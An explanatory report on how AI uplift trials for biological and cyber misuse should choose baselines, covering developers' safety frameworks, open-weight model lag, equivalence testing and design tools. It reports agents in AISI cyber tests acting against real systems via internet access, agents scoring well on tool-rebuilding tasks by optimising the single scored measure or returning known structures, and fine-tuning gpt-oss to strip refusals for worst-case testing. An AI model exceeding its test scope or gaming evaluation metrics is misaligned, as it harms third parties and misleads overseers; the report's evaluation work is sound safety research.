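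A ratio threshold would work even worse with a moving baseline. Release 1 multiplies the success rate by 1.4, but release 5 multiplies it by only 1.15 because its baseline is higher. Releases 1 and 2 would exceed a limit of 1.25, while the three more capable models that follow would fall below it.

Steps of 4 percentage points are also hard to measure. With 100 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between 26% and 30% would be about ±12 points. A trial of the same size would easily detect the whole rise from 10% to 30%.

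In a 2025 report on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls this gradual accumulation "risk creep". Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. Alaga and Chen warn that shifting to post-AI baselines could make each model's added risk seem acceptable while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

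Supporters of a dated baseline also object to letting one company's release loosen the safety standard that others must meet. When a careless company releases a dangerous model, it raises Y(K), the performance people can reach without M, so every later model appears to add less. Williams and colleagues argue that the least responsible company could in effect set the standard for the industry. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

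European transport regulation includes a rule that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. This rule prevents danger from increasing when each new system replaces an old one, as usually happens in railway signalling. But a new AI model adds to the models that attackers already have, so the danger can grow even if each model is no more dangerous than the last.

Fixing the baseline at one date also has problems. The Frontier Model Forum notes that threats change over time, partly for reasons unrelated to AI. It also argues that a developer held to an old standard could fall behind less careful competitors, and might be unable to keep to that standard without common rules for the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections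 would set the pace, which could make the world less safe.

Dated baselines also become less informative as models improve. Suppose another company releases an exact copy of release 5. The copy adds 20 points measured from the starting date, the same as the original, although attackers gain nothing new from it. Eventually every capable model exceeds the threshold, and the test no longer distinguishes an important release from a redundant one. Supporters can reply that the test still correctly identifies which models need safeguards, because an attacker could use either model and protecting the original achieves little unless the copy is equally protected.

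The argument for a current baseline is also incomplete. If a release matters for what it changes, its effect on other developers counts too. Each release raises the baseline for the next company, which may then decide that it needs fewer safeguards. An uplift trial cannot measure this effect, so a low figure against a current baseline understates what the release changes. How much it understates depends on how readily other companies follow, and there is little evidence on this.

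### Two equal models on the same day

Suppose developers A and B release equally capable models on the same morning. People succeed 10% of the time with neither model and 30% of the time with either one or both. Developer A includes B's model in its baseline and calculates

Y(K + A + B) − Y(K + B) = 30% − 30% = 0.

B does the same calculation with A's model in the baseline and also gets zero. Both calculations are correct, but the two releases together raised the success rate by 20 points.

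The developers misuse the zeros. Each zero holds only if the other developer releases its model. If B held back, A's uplift would be 20 points. Two cautious developers could therefore both release their models because each expected the other to, even though neither would release a model that added 20 points on its own.

If the baseline is either the internet without AI or a dated toolkit, each model adds 20 points, so both are correctly identified as dangerous. Adding the two figures would count the same increase twice. Each model also adds 20 points over a baseline limited to models already on the market, because neither had been released when the developers ran their tests. But if B waited a day and tested again, the baseline would include A's model and B's uplift would be zero. Under this baseline, a developer can make its model look safer by letting a competitor release first.

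One solution is to divide the 20 points equally, as the Shapley value does in this case. The shares then add up to the right total, but each can still fall below a threshold if there are enough developers. With five equal models released on the same day, each developer's share would be 4 points, and all five would pass the 5-point test.

Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a miner who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can argue that the miner would have become ill even without exposure at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable, because asking whether the harm would have happened without any one company would excuse all of them.

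For AI models, this approach means testing A and B together. The control arm gets neither model, the treatment arm gets both, and each developer adopts safeguards appropriate to the combined result of 20 points. A bundled treatment, which gives participants several models at once, suits this purpose because the joint effect is what matters. The approach requires developers to share plans before a release, or an outside body to run the test.

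### Baselines in developers' safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities would make them strengthen safeguards or stop a release. Most of these frameworks refer to a baseline, but Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify which kind they were using. The table summarizes their wording. For Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, it is based on the versions that Williams and colleagues quoted in October 2025.

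| Developer | Version | Baseline | Role of other companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Best AI models of 2023, for novel chemical and biological weapons | May help to justify a decision, with extra disclosure |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Tools available in 2021, for known biological and chemical threats | May justify weaker safeguards, under conditions |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | May justify weaker security |
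| Meta | February 2025 | Everything except the model itself | Part of the threshold |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Tools and information now available | Open-weight models count |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Not stated |

Anthropic's 2023 date appears in a footnote to its policy and applies to only one threshold, which covers AI that could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon. As an example of "otherwise", the footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The policy gives no date for known weapons. Anthropic applied the date more broadly in its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, where it said it measured chemical and biological uplift relative to the tools available in 2023.

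Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. The current policy sets rules for how the company may use this argument. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument to proceed, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how they affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the risk report.

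Anthropic limits marginal arguments to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". An open-weight model's risks fit that description, but a closed model's may not, because its developer could still withdraw it or improve its safeguards. Competitors can also raise Anthropic's standard. If all rivals with models capable of automating AI research can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic commits to matching their protections or delaying its own work.

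The same revision ended Anthropic's commitment to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), notes that earlier versions always warned that the company might revise key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the honesty about these limits but expresses concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

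OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses different baselines for different dangers. A model reaches the "High" biological and chemical threshold if it gives novices meaningful help beyond unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For AI that speeds up AI research, the comparison is with OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. The cybersecurity threshold refers to "existing bottlenecks" without giving a date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, keeps the 2021 baseline for its middle tier of chemical and biological risk. Its lowest tier covers models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", but the framework does not specify whether AI-written search answers count.

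OpenAI uses a fixed date to determine whether a model needs strong safeguards, but a separate clause lets it adjust those safeguards in response to a rival. According to the text Williams and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has a model with high or critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

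That last requirement prevents two developers from using the same clause against each other, because they can't each be more protective than the other. But a third developer with very weak safeguards could still give both a reason to relax theirs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the critical cybersecurity threshold.

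Google DeepMind's version from September 2025 allows lower security for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. A few months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had quoted a different condition from Google, which referred to widely available models that had not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. Meeting the earlier condition is some evidence that a model's capabilities are tolerable, because similar models have been available for some time without causing serious harm. Meeting the September 2025 condition suggests only that better security for one more model would achieve little while similar models are poorly secured, and the capabilities may still be dangerous.

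Meta's test is the most permissive when several companies have similar models. Under its framework, a model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If companies A and B release equal models on the same day, either model could enable the scenario without the other, so neither would count as critical. Microsoft's reference to currently available open-weight models would catch both, provided that each company finished its assessment before the other's release. Amazon's wording does not specify whether other AI models count as existing tools, and the company's own trial gave controls a traditional search engine.

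The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Williams and colleagues think the code lets a developer consider comparisons with open models when deciding how to secure its own model, but they find it less clear whether the developer may do so when choosing safety measures. There is a practical reason to treat the two differently. Preventing the theft of a model's parameters does little good if an attacker can download an equally capable model for free, but refusals and monitoring on a popular chatbot may still stop people who do not know about the downloadable model or cannot run it.

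### Reporting both baselines

Developers can use different baselines for different purposes. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI. Anthropic has promised to disclose high absolute risk even when its own contribution is small, which partly amounts to reporting against both baselines. An uplift trial with enough arms can produce both figures directly. Here is an invented result from a trial with four arms.

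| Toolkit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Internet without AI | 10% |
| Internet and M | 28% |
| Internet and other current models | 26% |
| Internet, other current models and M | 30% |

M adds 18 points for people who have no other AI and 4 points for people who have the best alternatives. All the models together add 20 points. A developer could describe M as safe by publishing only the 4 points, while a critic who cited only the 18 could call it a major new danger. Publishing all four success rates lets readers check both claims.

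A trial without the "internet and M" arm would cost less, and would still show that AI as a whole adds 20 points and that M adds 4 to the current toolkit. But it could not show how much M helps someone who has no other model. This matters if open-weight models are hard to run or if many attackers don't know about them. It also matters if rivals later withdraw their closed models or strengthen their safeguards, because attackers would then rely more on M. Because the trial uses today's internet, the 18 points only approximate the uplift over a toolkit from 2021 or 2023.

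A developer's response should depend on how much M adds to each toolkit. If M adds a lot to both, withholding it or protecting it strongly would prevent much of the harm. If it adds a lot to the internet alone but little to the current toolkit, as in the table, one developer's caution will achieve less, and other companies' models need attention too. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk from AI by the time it becomes unacceptably high. That could mean common safeguards across the industry, or measures that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as checks on people who order dangerous biological materials.

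## Updating old findings as open-weight models improve

An uplift figure measures what a model M adds to a baseline toolkit K at the time of the study. As stronger models replace M, the figure understates what people can now do with AI. K also improves, mainly because developers keep publishing better open-weight models, so the figure overstates what M still adds.

The numbers below are invented and cover one task over 18 months. At each date, a developer tests its newest closed model by giving it to people who also have the internet and the best open-weight model then available. People with the internet alone succeed 10% of the time at every date.

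| Date | Internet and best open-weight model | The same toolkit plus the new closed model | Uplift over the open-weight baseline | Gain over the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 14% | 30% | 16 points | 20 points |
| Early 2026 | 28% | 40% | 12 points | 30 points |
| Late 2026 | 44% | 50% | 6 points | 40 points |

The uplift falls from 16 points to 6 while the success rate rises from 30% to 50%. The change in uplift is the rise in Y(K + M) minus the rise in Y(K), which here is 20 − 30 = −10 points. People with the newest AI succeed more often, and most of their ability now comes from models that nobody can withdraw, but someone who saw only the uplift column would think the danger was shrinking. The mid-2025 model would probably add nothing to the late-2026 toolkit, although the model itself has not changed.

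### How far open-weight models trail

How quickly a result becomes outdated depends on how soon open-weight models catch up with the tested model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated this lag using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each open-weight model, the method finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

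The lag also depends on the measurement date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on November 4. The lag grew to 93 days over the next 29 days because no better open-weight model came out.

The estimated lag between open-weight and closed models is longer for cybersecurity than for general capability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate for general capability was an average lag of four months.

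If open-weight models trail closed ones by L months on a task, a closed model's uplift over an open-weight baseline will mostly disappear about L months after the closed model's release. For example, Active Site's laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. With a lag of three or four months, open-weight models would have matched them on general benchmarks before the end of that year, before the trial's paper came out in 2026.

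### Why the lag depends on the task

A general index averages over subjects such as mathematics, coding and science, and a model can be much better at some of these than at the tasks an attacker cares about. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was only 95 days behind at release by Raschka's measure. But when British and American government testing bodies tested its hacking ability in July 2026, it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

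Open-weight models can also lag closed models by less in cyber capabilities than in general capabilities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of a closed model from December 2025 and its cyber capabilities similar to those of one from February 2026, so its cyber lag was about two months shorter than its general lag. Because the difference can go in either direction, researchers cannot convert one lag into the other with a fixed correction.

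Open-weight models tend to lag further behind the frontier on longer tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated networks, though AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, the model ranked close to several leading closed models overall but solved none of the scenarios in a suite of long attacks.

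Developers can also train models, deliberately or not, on questions from public benchmarks. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. A general index may therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are on unfamiliar problems.

Refusals, by contrast, can make the lag between open-weight and closed models shorter for attackers than the lag between the models' best scores. An attacker can use all of an open-weight model's ability but may get only part of a closed model's. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

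Finally, a lag in months does not measure the gap in performance. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, when two closed models came out. A four-month lag can make a large difference to what people can do just after such a jump, but may make very little in a period without one.

### Rerunning the tasks with an open-weight arm

Because of these differences, the most reliable update is a new trial on the original tasks. The researchers would:

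1. Keep the original tasks, grading rubric, time limits and recruitment criteria.
2. Choose the open-weight model that does best on similar tasks, remove its refusals, and give it the same search and other tools as the tested model.
3. Randomly assign new participants to the internet alone, the internet plus the open-weight model, or the internet plus both that model and the tested model.
4. Have graders score the new work mixed with a sample of the old, without knowing which is which.

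The new trial repeats the first trial's internet-only arm because search engines, published papers and participants' familiarity with AI all change. The new arm measures how much results have shifted for these reasons. The old work in the grading sample shows whether graders have become stricter or more lenient.

The tested model may also have changed while keeping the same name. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of whether models refuse hazardous biology questions and answer harmless ones. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score on the harmless questions jumped from about 37% to 57%. Researchers comparing a new open-weight result with an old result for that model could mistake a change in its refusals for a difference in ability.

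AISI's comparisons use a simpler version of this approach, without human participants. AISI now has 96 short hacking tasks but scored GLM-5.2 on the 70 that allow comparison with older models. It then used all 96 tasks and a larger computing budget to check which closed models matched GLM-5.2, and the matches stayed the same.

### Linking studies through a shared arm

Researchers can sometimes update a result without testing the old model again. Suppose a 2025 trial compared M with the internet alone, and a 2026 trial with the same tasks compared an open-weight model O with the internet alone. Researchers can then compare M and O indirectly, because both trials have an internet-only arm. Medical researchers compare drugs this way when separate trials have tested each one against a placebo.

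| Trial | Internet alone | Internet and model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, model M | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| 2026, model O | 25% | 48% | 23 points |

M's gain is 7 points larger than O's (30 − 23). Comparing 50% with 48% directly would show a difference of only 2 points, because the 48% includes the improvement that the internet-only group also made between the trials.

The price is precision, because the uncertainty of both trials enters the answer. If SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two gains, the standard error of the linked estimate is

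√(SE₁² + SE₂²).

With 100 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval is 7 ± 18 points. A single trial of M against O with 100 people in each arm would give about ±14 points.

The answer also depends on whether researchers measure the gain as a difference or a ratio. M multiplied the success rate by 2.5 in 2025. If that ratio held in 2026, M would raise the success rate from 25% to 62.5%, which is 14.5 points above O instead of 7. The two trials don't show which of the two, if either, stays constant from one year to the next.

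Linking studies through a shared arm works only if that arm is the same in each study. If AI answers appeared in the 2026 controls' search results, O's gain would look too small and M's advantage too large. RAND, OpenAI and Los Alamos all had internet-only controls, but they set different tasks, so nobody can link their results this way.

An open-weight model can serve as the shared arm that links two trials. The Beam trial compared a new model with Kimi K3. If another trial on the same tasks compared Kimi K3 with the internet alone, adding the two gains would estimate the new model's uplift over the internet alone. Companies retire closed models, but researchers who save an open-weight model's files and settings can run the same version years later.

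### Projecting from benchmarks

The formula that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest is fitted to benchmark scores and uplift from past trials. It can also predict the uplift from an open-weight model that no trial has tested, which is faster and cheaper than running a new trial.

Suppose trials of models that scored 30% and 50% on a benchmark found uplifts of 10 and 20 points over internet access alone. A straight line through those results predicts an uplift of 15 points for an open-weight model that scores 40%, and 30 points for one that scores 70%. The first prediction lies between two measured results, but the second assumes that the trend continues beyond the highest-scoring model tested with people. It may not, because users can fail to draw out or recognise a model's best answers. On one benchmark, the novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues scored about half as much as the models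 did alone.

The scores also need to be comparable. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, runs many developers' models with identical configurations and publishes their scores on a public dashboard. But a newer model does not improve on every test, so the predicted uplift can rise or fall depending on the benchmark chosen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict performance in a physical laboratory. Another way to update a result without recruiting people is to use newer models to reanalyse transcripts from past laboratory trials.

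### Testing for equivalence

Developers often want to show that a new model adds nothing important to what open-weight models already provide. A trial that finds "no significant difference" does not by itself show this. The result means only that chance could plausibly explain the observed gap, which can happen even when the true gap is large.

Suppose ten people use an open-weight model and three succeed, while ten others use the new model and six succeed. The success rate has doubled, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.37). The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −12 to +72 points, so the new model could be slightly less helpful than the open-weight model or far more helpful. Smaller trials are more likely to find no significant difference, so a developer can benefit from testing too few people.

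An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the developer. Before the trial, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the models. If the whole interval lies between the negative and positive values of the margin, they can conclude that the models are equivalent at the 5% significance level. In a safety test, usually only the upper end matters, because a new model that is less useful to attackers is not a safety concern.

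Suppose that 26 of 100 people succeed with the open-weight model and 30 of 100 with the new one. The interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +14 points. With a margin of 5 points, the result shows neither a significant difference nor equivalence, so the trial was too small to tell. If the two models were equal, a trial would need about 1,000 people in each arm for an 80% chance of keeping the upper end of the interval below 5 points, or about 250 in each arm for a margin of 10 points.

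Informal comparisons are even less able to show equivalence. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) gave several models one question about a routine laboratory method, and Quick, an expert in the subject, graded the answers. The open-weight models scored between 60% and 85%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. Constantinides and Quick describe this as a single example. DeepSeek's model scored 60% or 85% depending on its reasoning-effort setting, and that 25-point difference is larger than the difference between Claude Opus 5 and any other model.

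### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

The fullest published comparison of a new release with existing open and closed models dates from August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since 2019. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the model would add to existing technology, because OpenAI could not intervene after release.

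An attacker could retrain the model, so testing only the released version would have missed the worst case. Wallace and colleagues therefore made modified versions by training the model first to stop refusing requests and then to do as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model.

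| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
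| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |

The comparison with o3 concerns absolute capability. OpenAI had judged that o3 was below its "High" risk threshold, so a model that did no better than o3 was probably below it too. The comparison with other open-weight models concerns marginal risk. The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest of these models, though often only by a little. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and that its marginal risk was small. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

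Wallace and colleagues gave only gpt-oss the extra training. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen might have improved with the same treatment, so the study probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, which supports the conclusion that gpt-oss added little. However, the researchers did not set a margin in advance for what would count as little, and some of their confidence intervals were several points wide. The cybersecurity result is weaker evidence about marginal risk because o3 was the only comparison. The study also had no human participants, so it did not measure uplift directly.

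The baseline changed during the work. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio finished its analysis, so its four tests compare gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1 but not with the two newer models. Open-weight models have since improved so much that gpt-oss probably adds almost nothing to an attacker's options. Wallace and colleagues had warned about risk creep from successive open-weight releases and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

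### Comparisons from 2026

Independent testers now often compare a new model with existing ones. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared it with leading closed and open-weight models. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested. It scored 56.2% on a test of molecular biology methods, 64.7% on questions about dangerous human pathogens, and 53.2% on rare specialist knowledge. It outperformed the human experts on all four tests. These results show high absolute capability, but estimating what GPT-5.5 added would require subtracting the best open-weight score on each test.

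SecureBio's scoring complicates the subtraction because it leaves out questions that a model refuses. This makes sense for measuring knowledge, but it means that two models' scores can cover different questions. Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test while refusing more than 90% of it, and the questions it answered may have been easier. An open-weight model that refuses nothing would be scored on the whole test. Comparing models only on questions that both answered would avoid this problem.

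GPT-5.5's virology result was the highest for only a few months. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the same test, roughly three points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model also did slightly better on the pathogen questions but worse on molecular biology and specialist knowledge.

In cybersecurity, open-weight models have kept pace with rapidly improving frontier models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, an open-weight model, matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, about five months after Mythos 5 was released in June. AISI found that the gap between open-weight and closed models had stayed roughly the same since July, while the capability available to anyone who downloads a model had risen. A developer that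 measured only its lead over open-weight models would have seen little change.

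## Whether the toolkit should include biological design tools and other specialised software

Besides rival chatbots, attackers can use the software that scientists and security professionals work with, much of which is free. If the tested model M helps novices use these programs, a trial without them will understate M's uplift. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to give testers such software and, if so, in which arms of the trial.

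### What the different tools do

A biological design tool is an AI system trained on biological data that predicts or designs molecules or sequences. ProteinMPNN, for example, takes the three-dimensional shape of a protein's backbone and proposes a chain of amino acids that should fold into that shape. Users typically enter structures or sequences instead of questions in English, and get structures or sequences back. Someone who doesn't know what to design, or how to judge the output, gets little from these tools.

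| Tool | What it produces | What it adds for a tester |
|---|---|---|
| General language model | Explanations, plans and code | Advice, and help with using everything else |
| Biological database | Records of known genes, proteins and experiments | Facts to look up, but no new designs |
| Code execution | The output of programs | Data analysis, and a way to run other software |
| Biological design tool | Predictions about molecules, and new designs | Candidates that are not in any database |
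| Standard security software | Scans of networks and analyses of programs | A faster search for weaknesses in computer systems |

The categories overlap in practice, because a language model that can execute code can run a design tool for the user or write a simple one itself.

### What an attacker could obtain

The argument for including design tools is that a study should give testers what the relevant attacker can obtain, that many of these tools are public, and that AI agents can now operate them for people who could not do so themselves.

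If a trial is meant to predict what a release would change, it makes sense to give participants the tools an attacker would have. Attackers can obtain thousands of free programs but will use only a few, so the toolkit should contain those they would plausibly use for the task. Participants with ordinary internet access can in principle already download public design tools, but they usually lack a powerful enough computer, the time to install the software and the knowledge that it exists. A program that takes a day to set up would have been useless in OpenAI's five-hour GPT-4 study. In practice, including a tool means installing it on a suitable machine and telling participants about it, which leaves them better equipped than an attacker who has to manage alone.

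Many design tools are public. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes specialised biological models as typically open-weight and smaller than the leading language models, which makes them easier to train, share and modify. Some developers withhold details of a tool's methods, design or data to protect its commercial value or to limit misuse, as AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains. Attackers cannot download those tools, but this is not a good reason to leave them out of the toolkit if an agent can rebuild them from published descriptions.

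Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, a joint project of AISI and SecureBio, tested whether agents can. They asked four coding agents to build and train their own versions of three tools:

- ProteinMPNN, which is public and dates from 2022
- RFdiffusion3, a more complex public tool from 2025 that generates protein structures
- a closed tool for designing drug-like molecules, which the researchers do not name for commercial reasons

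Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor and the training data, but no internet access. It received either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool on one measure, as a percentage of the original's score. For RFdiffusion3, they tested only the generation of single protein backbones, a small part of what the tool can do. The table gives the average of three attempts with the full paper.

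| Agent | ProteinMPNN | Closed molecular tool | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 109.5% | 100.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 99.5% | 99.6%, by looking up known structures |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 99.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 76.7% | 99.9% | 18.2% |

All four agents roughly matched the closed tool, but the only measure was the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid, which left little room for improvement. Claude Opus 5 beat the original ProteinMPNN. The researchers attribute this to the agent optimising for the one measure they scored, and do not claim that it built a better tool overall. No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. Attempts cost about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool. By comparison, dozens of academics worked on OpenFold, an earlier project to retrain a well-known protein-structure tool from scratch.

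The agents may have remembered some of the public code from their training. An automated judge found clear or suggestive signs of recall in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, but in only 3 of the 24 attempts for the closed tool. The average across agents for ProteinMPNN fell only modestly when the full paper was withheld, from 92.2% with the paper to 84.5% with the abstract.

More importantly, the researchers supplied the training data, but a developer who wants to restrict a tool can keep its data private, and an attacker would have to find or produce a substitute. ReproBAIT therefore supports treating some officially closed tools as obtainable if they are fairly simple and suitable data are available. It does not justify giving testers copies of the most complex closed tools.

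### Whether agents can run the software for a novice

In recent evaluations, agents have done work that used to require a specialist. In August 2026, Anthropic described agents that designed binders, which are proteins made to attach to a chosen target. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview ran design campaigns of 24 to 48 hours against 16 targets without a human making any of the design decisions. However, Anthropic had written the working knowledge needed for such a campaign into the agents' prompt. A novice could not write that prompt but could reuse a published one.

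In SecureBio's ABLE test, a model uses biological AI tools to carry out a protein design workflow. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 did well on it, but SecureBio considered the result less conclusive than the model's scores on knowledge tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, includes two exploratory evaluations of similar abilities. Turner (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of both in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent and implement new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as predicting how stable a protein is or what an enzyme does. Graders separately score the method's originality and its accuracy on results the model has not seen. A model that scored well on both originality and accuracy could create new design tools as well as use existing ones.

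The other evaluation, by Sequitur Research, simulated several weeks of laboratory work. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, which meant planning the experiment, operating instruments, handling samples, recovering from mistakes and interpreting data without further guidance. The simulated laboratory was advanced and well resourced, so the results apply more to a state programme than to a lone novice. OpenAI does not yet have a threshold at which a result would count as concerning uplift.

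None of these evaluations measured how well a novice does with an agent's help. The user still has to choose a sensible goal and notice when something has gone wrong. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. The software that connects an agent to its tools can also fail. When Muthupandiyan and colleagues moved Kimi K3 from a simple control program to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, the model's ProteinMPNN score with the full paper fell from 71.9% to zero, probably because its tool commands stopped working. They made only one attempt under each program, but the same problem could easily occur in a human trial, and testers could mistake it for a lack of ability in the model. According to system card passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos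 5.2* (2026), teams in an exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 reported "significant operational issues" that Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tool use.

The premise about agents is therefore well supported for agents working alone but still uncertain for novices who rely on them. That uncertainty is a reason to run a trial with design tools.

Agents also make it harder to leave the software out. If the treatment arm has an agent with code execution, internet access and a good graphics processor, the agent may install a public design tool unprompted. Researchers who want a trial without design tools have to block them and should check the logs to see whether the block worked.

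### Hazards and ungradable designs

Design software could leave a participant with a dangerous design or new knowledge, and publishing the results could spread either further. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to test whether a version without safeguards would produce dangerous ideas in response to short, open-ended prompts. The experts worked in a secure environment, and OpenAI withheld the specific findings because they might draw attention to harmful insights.

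Harmless substitutes reduce the danger, as in the simulated laboratory. Researchers can also cut off the internet, as in ReproBAIT, but this takes away tools that a real attacker would have. In some of its cybersecurity tests, AISI gave agents internet access to mirror an attacker's tools. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents used this access to act against real systems. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

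Specialised software also takes time to learn, and a trial that allows too little time will mostly measure who learned fastest. Grading is the hardest problem. An expert can judge a written plan by reading it, but a new molecule has to be made and tested before anyone can be sure it works. Computer-based scores are a weak substitute for laboratory tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 100% on RFdiffusion3 because it returned known protein structures, which look realistic. Claude Opus 5's two best attempts scored about 60%, but almost none of the proteins contained a beta sheet, a common structural element found in 98 of the original tool's 100 designs. Muthupandiyan and colleagues noticed both problems only because they examined the proteins as well as the scores.

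Anthropic is retiring an automated test of DNA design for a similar reason. The scoring can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not, and the company doubts that the results are a meaningful guide to biological viability.

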